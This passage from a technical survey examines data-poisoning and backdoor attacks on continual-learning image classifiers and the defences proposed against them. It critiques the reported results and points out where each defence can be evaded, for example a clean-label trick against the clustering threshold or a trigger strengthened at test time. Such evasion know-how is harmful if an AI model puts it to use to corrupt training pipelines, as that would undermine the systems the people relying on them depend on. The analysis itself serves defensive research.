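PACOL's advantage over label flipping is that its images can be harder to filter out, though they were not in every test. In a test on digits, Liu and Ditzler discarded the 5% of images farthest from their class average. This removed 98.5% of the images with flipped labels but only 7.8% of PACOL's, barely more than the 5% that random deletion would remove. On CIFAR-10, a different filter that used the network's internal features caught 57.7% of PACOL's images and 52.9% of those with flipped labels.

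### Delayed forgetting and reconstructed data

Kang and colleagues' attack uses a trigger only during training. They mislabel some images and mark each with a pattern that depends on the image. While the task is current, the network associates the false labels with the marks and classifies clean images correctly. When the generator later produces images for replay, it reproduces the false labels but loses most of the marks, so the network learns to mislabel unmarked images. On split MNIST, with a quarter of the images mislabelled, accuracy on each task was nearly 100% while the task was current and fell to about 25% once the learner moved on. A test at the end of each task would miss the problem unless it also covered earlier tasks.

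*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who has the model and the next task's data but no old data. The attacker reconstructs rough versions of the old images from the model, then designs noise for the new images to raise the model's error on the old ones. For EWC on CIFAR-100, the strongest noise lowered accuracy on old tasks by an average of 29.1 points from its level when the network learned them, compared with 5.2 points without an attack. Random noise of the same strength caused a loss of 12.2 points, so careful design accounts for only part of the damage. The attack was also conspicuous because accuracy on the new task fell from 68.3% to 25.5%, and a more cautious version still reduced it to 42.2%.

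### Blurring the images of one task

The attacker in the study by Pawlak and colleagues sees only the current task's data and has no access to the model or to other tasks. Because the attacker cannot calculate gradients for an old task, they poison images with a standard distortion such as blur and keep the correct labels. The table shows final accuracy, in per cent, for LwF on class-incremental split CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisons the third of five tasks.

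| Tasks tested | No attack | Both classes blurred | One class blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poisoned task | 62.3 | 59.1 | 43.8 |
| The poisoned task | 50.2 | 39.9 | 41.9 |
| After the poisoned task | 63.9 | 65.4 | 50.2 |

Blurring one class damaged other tasks far more than blurring both, although it altered half as many images. If only one class is blurred, the network can separate the two classes by sharpness instead of content. Sharpness then works somewhat like a trigger that is present in every ordinary image. Test images are all sharp, so the network assigns too many of them to the unblurred class, a pattern Pawlak and colleagues found in its errors.

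When the same network trained on all ten classes at once, blurring the same class did not reduce accuracy on the other tasks. Clean images of the other classes were present throughout that training, so the network learned not to rely on sharpness. A store of 2,000 clean examples protected continual learners in the same way.

Stronger protection against forgetting did not solve the problem. When Pawlak and colleagues increased its strength tenfold, the relative loss on later tasks fell from 12.6% to 7.4%, but the loss on earlier tasks rose from 3.1% to 7.1%. They also tested EWC, but it scored only 18.2% on split CIFAR-10 even without an attack, so the attack had little knowledge to destroy.

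The attack needs a lot of poisoned data. In tests on CIFAR-100, blurring 80% of the images in half of a task's classes did much less damage than blurring all of them. But a defender may not notice even this much if the validation images come from the same supplier, because those images are blurred too and the network does reasonably well on them.

Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, attack tasks the model has not yet learned. In one attack, they relabel all of one task's images as a class that arrives in a later task. On CIFAR-10, with one class per task, this lowered accuracy on the next class by up to 40%. They also tried small changes to the earlier task's images, but the results were mixed. For iCaRL, one version improved accuracy on the next class in five of eight cases. Kluss and Bunzel believe they are the first to attack a continual learner's ability to learn new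 tasks, but Pawlak and colleagues had measured such damage a year earlier.

### Attacks on stored examples

Stored examples protect a learner only if they are correct and the learner replays them sensibly. Ariffin et al. gave a random wrong label to every example in their intrusion-detection system's replay memory. Accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, even when the memory held only 1% of each class's training data.

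The model tested by Ariffin et al. seems to have still learned the newest task, although they conclude that it could no longer learn even that. The newest task's attacks make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test records, or 0.52%, so a model that recognised only those attacks would get almost exactly the observed score. A model trained without any replay also got almost exactly that score. The false labels seem mainly to have cancelled the protection that replay provides.

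An operator would notice this collapse immediately. Ariffin et al. used the same access to plant a backdoor that was much harder to notice. Their figures for its success are uncertain because they estimated them indirectly and three of the nine estimates exceeded 100%.

The insider in *Amnesia*, who controls only which stored examples return to training, must keep the number of replayed examples fixed and the mix of classes close to normal. Let p₀(c) be class c's normal share of replay, p(c) its share under attack and u_c an estimate of how much harm replaying that class will do, which by default is its recent training loss. The insider chooses p to

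maximise Σ_c u_c · p(c), subject to D(p ‖ p₀) ≤ δ,

where D measures how far the two mixes differ. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of this kind, the solution is

p(c) ∝ p₀(c) · exp(α · u_c),

with α as large as the limit permits. On split CIFAR-10, this attack lowered the final accuracy of experience replay from 50.4% to 29.3%.

The change in class mix was probably too small to cause this loss by itself. The study reports that 95% of batches used no more than about 5% of the permitted divergence of 0.1, or 0.005. By a standard inequality, a divergence that small can shift at most

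√(0.005 / 2) = 5%

of the replayed examples between classes, or two or three of the 50 in each batch. But the insider also chooses examples within each class, favouring those with the highest loss. Repeatedly replaying the same few difficult examples could do much of the damage, and an audit that counts only classes would not detect it.

### Which attackers are realistic?

The table compares these attacks with a backdoor.

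| Attack | What the attacker needs | False labels? | What suffers | How visible the damage is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Data from at least one task; ability to mark inputs at test time | Usually | Inputs with the trigger | Tests on clean inputs miss it |
| Label flipping (Liu and Ditzler) | Images from the old task | Yes | The old task | Clear in a test of that task |
| PACOL (Liu and Ditzler) | Images from the old task; the model or a stand-in | No | The old task | Often small, but measurable on that task |
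| Poisoned generator (Kang and colleagues) | Data from each poisoned task; stand-in models | Yes | Poisoned tasks, after the learner moves on | Hidden while the task is current |
| *BrainWash* (Abbasi and colleagues) | The model and the next task's data | No | Old tasks and the new one | Clear even on the new task |
| Blurring (Pawlak and colleagues) | Most of the data for at least half of a task's classes | No | The poisoned task and others | Poisoned validation data can hide it |
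| Label exchange (Kluss and Bunzel) | All of one task's data; a label from a later task | Yes | The later task | Clear once the later task arrives |
| Biased replay (*Amnesia*) | Control over which examples return | No | Old tasks | Clear in tests of old tasks; audits of class mix may miss it |
| Flipped replay memory (Ariffin et al.) | Permission to change stored examples | Yes | Nearly all old knowledge | Immediate |

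Pawlak and colleagues base their criticism of earlier work on the case of a company that buys data from several suppliers. Each supplier sees only its own data, has no access to the model and does not know when the company will use the data. They object that such a supplier could not carry out *BrainWash*, which requires the model, or PACOL, which requires data from more than one task. They also list PACOL as requiring the model, but this overlooks the two versions that use a stand-in model. Their objection about data is also weaker where images of the old task are easy to obtain.

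Their own attacker needs less knowledge but far more control over the data. Such control is plausible if one supplier provides a whole task, but much less so if several suppliers contribute to each class. The attacker can also poison only one task, an extreme case of what *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* calls an infrequent attack. Any stored examples from earlier tasks are therefore clean, which Pawlak and colleagues call unrealistic. An attacker who had also poisoned earlier tasks might defeat the protection that stored examples gave in their tests.

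The two attacks on stored examples require inside access. An attacker who can rewrite a replay memory could plant a backdoor instead of flipping labels, and would have good reason to do so unless they only wanted to disable the system. Controlling only which examples are chosen requires less access, since compromising the software that selects training batches would be enough.

The damage is also easier to notice if the defender keeps labelled examples of old tasks for testing. If the learner stores no old data, the defender may be able to test only the current task. But a small test set would be enough to detect the larger effects. On split MNIST, label flipping lowered the score from 87% to 23%. With 50 test images, chance variation in a score of 87% is about 5 points, so that drop would be unmistakable.

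## Defences and their limits

Tests on clean images can reveal forgetting, but they miss a backdoor. In *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022) divide existing defences into those that filter the training data, those that screen inputs once the model is in use, and those that inspect and repair the trained model. Researchers designed most of these defences for stationary classifiers.

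Continual learning weakens the assumptions behind these defences. Data filters usually assume that only a small share of the data is poisoned, but in the single-task attacks of Pawlak and colleagues, the attacker poisons most of a task, including its validation images. Repairing a model requires clean examples of everything it should still be able to do, and the learner may have deleted those from its old tasks. The defender also has to repeat the check for every task, because training on each new task starts from whatever model passed the last check.

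Attackers can also design backdoors to evade particular defences. The persistent backdoors of Guo and colleagues, for example, got past the detector SentiNet and largely survived the repair method I-BAU.

### Finding the poison by clustering

Zhong and colleagues tested a data filter called activation clustering against their own attack. A poisoned network gives the label "0" both to ordinary zeros and to a 7 with a checkerboard in the corner, but for different reasons, so the two kinds of image should produce different activity inside the network. The defender looks for this difference after each task.

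1. Sort the task's training images by the label that the network now gives them.
2. For each label, record the activity of the penultimate hidden layer on every image, and compress it to two numbers per image.
3. Split these points into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and measure how cleanly the groups separate.
4. If the groups for one label separate unusually well, and one group is about as large as the expected number of poisoned images, treat that group as poison.
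5. Correct the labels of the images in that group and train the network on them again.

The test used a DGR learner in the domain-incremental setting, with 3,000 stamped images (a 5% poison rate) in the last of ten tasks. The attacker's chosen label, "0", gave the cleanest split. The suspicious group contained 3,021 images, 2,896 of them poisoned. The filter caught 96.53% of the poisoned images, and about 96% of the images it flagged were poisoned. The average of the flagged images clearly showed the checkerboard.

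The filter missed 104 poisoned images. The same attack had succeeded against EWC with 60, so deleting the flagged images and retraining might not be enough. Correcting the flagged images' labels should work better, because the network would then train on 2,896 stamped images with true labels and only 104 with false ones. Zhong and colleagues do not report how often the trigger still worked after this repair. With DGR, the defender would also have to repair the generator, which trained on the same poisoned images. This problem did not arise in the test because no task followed the tenth.

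The test conditions favoured the filter. At a poison rate of 5%, about a third of the images labelled "0" are poisoned, so k-means has two large groups to separate. At 0.1%, only about 1% of them are poisoned, and k-means might split the ordinary zeros by handwriting style instead. Step 4 also requires a guess at the poison rate, which the attacker chooses. Zhong and colleagues did not test the filter on their own stealthier attack, which divided the poison and the trigger among several tasks.

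### Purification in a network that grows

A learner that freezes a separate expert for each task also freezes any backdoor the expert has learned, so the defender has to remove the poison before the expert is frozen. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* describes a defence for a learner of this kind, whose small experts share a frozen vision transformer.

When a task arrives, the learner sets aside every image whose label does not belong to that task. It then uses k-means on features from the frozen transformer to split each remaining class into two groups, and sets aside the tighter group because images with a shared trigger should resemble each other more than ordinary images of a class do. Some clean classes also fall naturally into two halves, so the learner keeps a class whole if the smaller group holds more than 35% of its images and the class is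 not unusually large.

The new expert trains for five passes on the images that remain. The learner then tries to recover some of the images it set aside. Its most confident expert predicts a new label for each one, and the learner keeps the label if the image passes a similarity test against the average image of that class. The new expert then trains for one more pass on the clean and recovered images together.

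At test time, the learner sends each image to the expert whose stored class averages lie closest to it. Choosing the most confident expert would be riskier, because a trigger can produce very high confidence.

The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate, in per cent, with 5% poison in every task. Tiny-ImageNet contains photographs of 200 kinds of object, split here into 20 tasks. CBACL is an attack on continual learners that blends a faint picture into an image and makes the features of triggered images more alike.

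| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.30 / – | 93.20 / – | 93.45 / – |
| *BadNets* | 99.10 / 0.37 | 90.94 / 0.07 | 91.19 / 0.15 |
| Latent task backdoor | 99.02 / 0.31 | 92.15 / 0.12 | 92.05 / 1.20 |
| CBACL | 99.17 / 0.51 | 91.50 / 0.45 | 91.80 / 0.50 |

Four existing defences did much worse in the same comparison. Against *BadNets*, they left attack success rates of 9% to 70%. The best of them, a form of fine-tuning that searches for flat solutions, held the rate to about 10%, but its clean accuracy was only 41% to 71%.

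The figures for these competing methods are not very reliable. Each comes from a single run, and the new method made six passes over each task while the others made one. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 39.19% on clean CIFAR-100 data and 74.44% when the data were poisoned, and poisoning cannot plausibly explain the improvement. In two places, different experiments have the same accuracy and the same attack success rate to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The new method's results are more reliable because three further runs on CIFAR-100 gave an average attack success rate of 0.08%, compared with 27.54% for the same network without the defence.

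Much of this success may come from the simplest step, which checks whether each label belongs to the current task. In one of the study's experiments on CIFAR-10, the attacker always used class 0, a label from the first task. The check catches all the poison in the other four tasks because class 0 should not appear there. If the main experiments also used one fixed label, clustering had to find poison in only one of the five CIFAR-10 tasks and one of the 20 Tiny-ImageNet tasks. The study does not report how much poison each step caught. An attacker who used a label from the current task would avoid the label check.

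The recovery step is also simpler than its description suggests. The study presents it as a comparison of loss gradients, which it says separate good labels from bad ones better than features do. But the classifier is linear. If h is the feature vector that enters it, p_y the probability it gives to label y, and W_y the weights for that label, the gradient is

∂L/∂W_y = (p_y − 1) · h.

The factor p_y − 1 is always negative, so every such gradient points in the direction of −h. The angle between two gradients equals the angle between the two feature vectors, so the test measures how similar the features are. Gradients probably appeared to work better because the study measured feature distance on the transformer's output alone, whereas h also includes the expert's features. According to the study, its comparison can mix two feature spaces.

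Recovery seems to add little once the rest of the defence is in place. In the three-run test, the learner without recovery scored 91.36% on clean images with an attack success rate of 0.14%, and the full system scored 91.16% and 0.08%. Those differences are within the variation between runs. In a separate test, adding recovery raised accuracy from 61.78% to 90.67%, but that version still chose the most confident expert. The full system's better routing may have solved the same problem.

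A clean-label attacker could exploit the rule about natural halves. Suppose the attacker stamps 40% of the images in one class and leaves their labels correct. The class keeps its normal size, and even if k-means separates the stamped images perfectly, the smaller group exceeds 35%, so the learner keeps everything. A false-label attack of the same strength would lose this protection because it would make the class unusually large.

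According to the study, the defence was not tested against attackers who adapt to it, and it could miss triggers that barely change an image's features. The study's proof that clustering works assumes that poisoned and clean images form well-separated groups. The defence also requires the defender to control training, which was not the case in the original latent task backdoor.

### Overpowering a faint trigger

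Umer's 2023 dissertation describes Adversary Aware Continual Learning (AACL), in which the defender trains the model on a visible decoy pattern instead of trying to find the poison. Because the attacker has to keep the trigger faint to hide it, the defender can use a much stronger pattern to try to make the model classify even triggered images correctly.

The decoy has to raise the true class's margin m(x) or reduce the trigger's contribution b. The correct class differs from image to image, so the decoy cannot do this by favouring one class. A plausible mechanism is that the model learns to rely on an image's content whenever the decoy is present. The defender would then need to add the decoy to images at test time too.

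The defender does not need to know the target task, the attacker's label, or the trigger's shape, size or location. Umer tested AACL on versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using methods that replay generated images and methods that replay stored ones. The abstracts of the dissertation and of Umer's 2024 journal article with Polikar call the gain in robustness considerable but give no figures.

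AACL's advantage depends on the attacker's pattern being weaker than the defender's decoy, and a bright square could be just as strong. Umer and Polikar argue that an audit of the training images easily exposes a visible trigger, so a defender could combine AACL with inspection or clustering. But an attacker could still use a faint pattern in the training data and a stronger version later, as the attack on prompt-based learners did when it tripled the trigger's strength at test time. An inspector would see nothing odd in the training data, and the decoy would face a stronger trigger than it was meant to overpower.

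### Using knowledge of who supplied the data

Poison enters through particular suppliers, and a defender can record who supplied each image. Dawson and colleagues use this record to keep any one supplier's false labels from reaching more than one model.

The defender trains a separate model for each supplier, using a semi-supervised algorithm that learns from that supplier's labelled images and from everyone else's images without their labels. If one supplier links a trigger to a false label, only that supplier's model is trained on the two together. An algorithm then combines the models' votes on each test image, estimating how much to trust each model.

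Dawson and colleagues tested this with five suppliers, one to three of whom were attackers. Each attacker provided 10% of the training data. The table gives the percentage accuracy on triggered images with one attacker.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | One model per supplier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.8 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.3 | 93.4 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.5 | 97.6 |

With three of the five suppliers malicious, accuracy on triggered images still averaged between 92.5% and 97.0%, depending on the trigger and dataset. Voting probably still worked because the attackers did not cooperate. Each used a different trigger and a different false label, so the two honest models could agree on the right answer while the other three disagreed with each other. Three attackers using the same trigger and label could outvote the honest models, as could one attacker who registered under three names.

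These attackers also used a crude method, stamping the trigger on every image they supplied and giving all the images the same label. A model trained on only one label would probably give that label to clean images too and get most of them wrong, so the voting algorithm could learn to discount its votes. If an attacker poisoned only part of the data, the model would vote sensibly until the trigger appeared.

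Dawson and colleagues tested the method only on stationary classifiers. It could work within a single task if several suppliers contribute to every class. It would fail if each supplier provides a whole task, as in Pawlak and colleagues' case, because no other model would have been trained on labelled examples of that task's classes. The defender would also have to maintain one continual learner per supplier, and each could forget.

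### Rejecting a whole task

If most of a task may be poisoned, the defender can judge the task as a whole. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the model before each task, training on the task, and checking how the model has changed. If the change looks suspicious, the defender restores the saved model and skips the task.

Their check compares the network's average activity on the task's images before and after training. Let d_l be the size of the change in layer l of a network with L layers. The detector adds up these changes from layer to layer and measures how steeply the total rises, as an angle:

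angle = arctan[(d_2 + d_3 + … + d_L) / (L − 1)].

This amounts to measuring the average change per layer after the first. To set a threshold, the defender trains several times on an early task known to be clean and takes, for example, the largest resulting angle. The defender then treats any later task with an angle above the threshold as poisoned.

Pawlak and colleagues tested the detector on their own blurring attack, using tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each. The detector caught 80% of attacks that blurred every class and 60% of those that blurred half the classes when the threshold was the largest clean angle. Lowering the threshold slightly, to the 90th percentile of the clean angles, raised these figures to 85% and 70%.

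The test set was small. The paper describes 8% of its tasks as poisoned, but the reported percentages fit 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, which would make 31% poisoned. They also imply one false alarm among the clean tasks. If 8 of every 100 tasks were poisoned and all the attacks blurred half the classes, the first threshold would catch about five attacks and reject about two clean tasks, so nearly a third of the rejected tasks would be harmless. In the class-incremental setting, the model never learns the classes in a rejected task, so an attacker could set off the alarm on purpose just to keep the model from learning them.

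This detector would probably miss a backdoor. If a share q of the images carries the trigger, the average activity is

(1 − q) · (average on clean images) + q · (average on triggered images).

At a poison rate of 1%, even a large response to the trigger barely changes this average. The detector already did worse when the attacker altered half the classes instead of all.

### When regularization can recover from poison

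How much poison could any such defence tolerate? In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan address this question for regularization methods. They describe the contest as a game that the two sides play at every task. The learner updates its parameters by

w_t = the w that minimises (average loss on task t) + ½ (w − w_{t−1})ᵀ H_t (w − w_{t−1}).

The defender chooses the matrix H_t, which sets how firmly each parameter stays near its old value, as the Fisher information does in EWC. The attacker knows the current model and data, and adds a disturbance of average squared size at most M to the images or labels. Excess risk is how much worse the model does over all tasks than the best single model could. The attacker wants to maximise it and the defender wants to minimise it. A defence succeeds if the excess risk shrinks to zero as the number of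 tasks T grows.

The answer depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large each disturbance can be, and whether the disturbances shift the data in a consistent direction or add noise that averages to zero. In this theory, "bounded" means M grows more slowly than T.

| Tasks poisoned | Size of disturbance | Consistent shift? | Can the learner recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee possible |
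| A constant share | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee possible |
| A fixed number | Unbounded | Yes or no | Yes, if it detects and discards poisoned tasks |
| A constant share | Bounded | No | Yes |

A toy example shows where these boundaries come from. Suppose that each of T tasks gives one noisy estimate of the same number w*, and the learner averages them. An attacker who shifts a share ρ of the estimates by s shifts the average by ρs, however many tasks there are. If the attacker instead adds random noise of variance M to those estimates, the variance of the average increases by ρM/T. As T grows, this increase vanishes if M grows more slowly than T, but not if M grows as fast as T.

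Now suppose that the attacker shifts just K estimates, each by √M. The squared error is

(K√M / T)² = K²M / T².

This disappears in the long run if M is no larger than about T, but a single very large shift could still do lasting damage. The learner therefore has to detect the largest attacks but can miss the others. Hu and Duan prove a result of this form for linear regression. With their detector, the excess risk is at most of order K²/(εT), where ε is the accepted chance of a false alarm at some point in the sequence.

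The paper's abstract states the negative result more strongly than the theorem does. According to the abstract, "no defense succeeds" when the attacker poisons a constant share of tasks with unbounded noise or shifts. The theorem proves only that for some problems, no choice of H_t can guarantee convergence. It does not cover replay methods, and failing to converge can mean a small permanent error instead of a ruined model. In the toy example, the permanent error ρs is small if the shift is small.

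### Detecting the rare attack and resisting the constant one

A large parameter change may mean that the new task is malicious, or that a clean task is correcting the model after an earlier attack. Hu and Duan's detector therefore compares the last two updates and cancels the influence of everything before them. If the resulting score is far above its recent average, the learner discards both updates because it cannot determine which task was poisoned.

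The exact form of the detector stores 3p² + 2p numbers for a model with p parameters, or about three trillion numbers for a model with a million parameters. An approximation that treats each parameter separately reduces this to a small multiple of p.

Hu and Duan divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks each and poisoned ten at random. The detector caught every attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, where the learner trained only a final layer on top of a pre-trained transformer, accuracy under attack stayed so stable that an operator monitoring it would have seen no sign of poisoning. Ten poisoned tasks out of 100 could be either a fixed number or a constant 10% share, so only a longer sequence of tasks would show which row of the table the experiment belongs to.

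Discarding suspicious tasks does not help when nearly all of them are poisoned. For constant but bounded noise, Hu and Duan instead choose H_t to strengthen protection in the directions where a disturbance would do the most damage. The error bound for an EWC-like rule depends on the single most sensitive direction, while their rule spreads the risk over several. Their rule also gave higher accuracy than EWC and iCaRL on CIFAR-100 under this kind of attack. iCaRL did better than plain EWC when attacks were rare, because its stored clean examples limited how much the model changed, but it did considerably worse than the regularization methods when attacks were frequent.

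### Why the theory says little about backdoors

Hu and Duan study attacks that raise average error, but a backdoor need not raise it. Clean data almost never contain the trigger, so a model can have an excess risk of zero and still misclassify every triggered image. A guarantee that excess risk vanishes therefore does not rule out a working backdoor.

Their proofs for linear regression use a stricter measure, the distance between the learned weights w and the true weights w*. If that distance vanishes, the prediction for a triggered input x + r also becomes correct, because

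(x + r) · w → (x + r) · w*.

In this special case, the guarantee would rule out a lasting backdoor. But the proof of recovery from rare attacks assumes that the attacker changes only labels, and so cannot stamp a trigger on the inputs. It also assumes that the data vary in every direction in a constant share of the tasks. Pixels that are dark in every clean image break this assumption. Clean data then give the learner no information about the weights on those pixels, and the same is true for a learner that uses EWC.

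The detector is also poorly suited to finding backdoors. Its score covers only the directions in which the data of two consecutive tasks both vary. A trigger placed in one task on pixels that are dark in the next task lies outside those directions. A few faintly marked images would also disturb the parameters much less than the large attacks the detector is designed to catch.

The negative result does not carry over directly to backdoors either. It shows that an attacker can keep average error from vanishing, not that a defender can never find or remove a trigger. But Hu and Duan's explanation is that a malicious shift can look exactly like a real change between tasks, and that does apply to backdoors. If every sign with a yellow square in a new batch of images is labelled as a speed limit, the learner cannot tell from that batch alone whether the square is a trigger or part of a new sign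 design.
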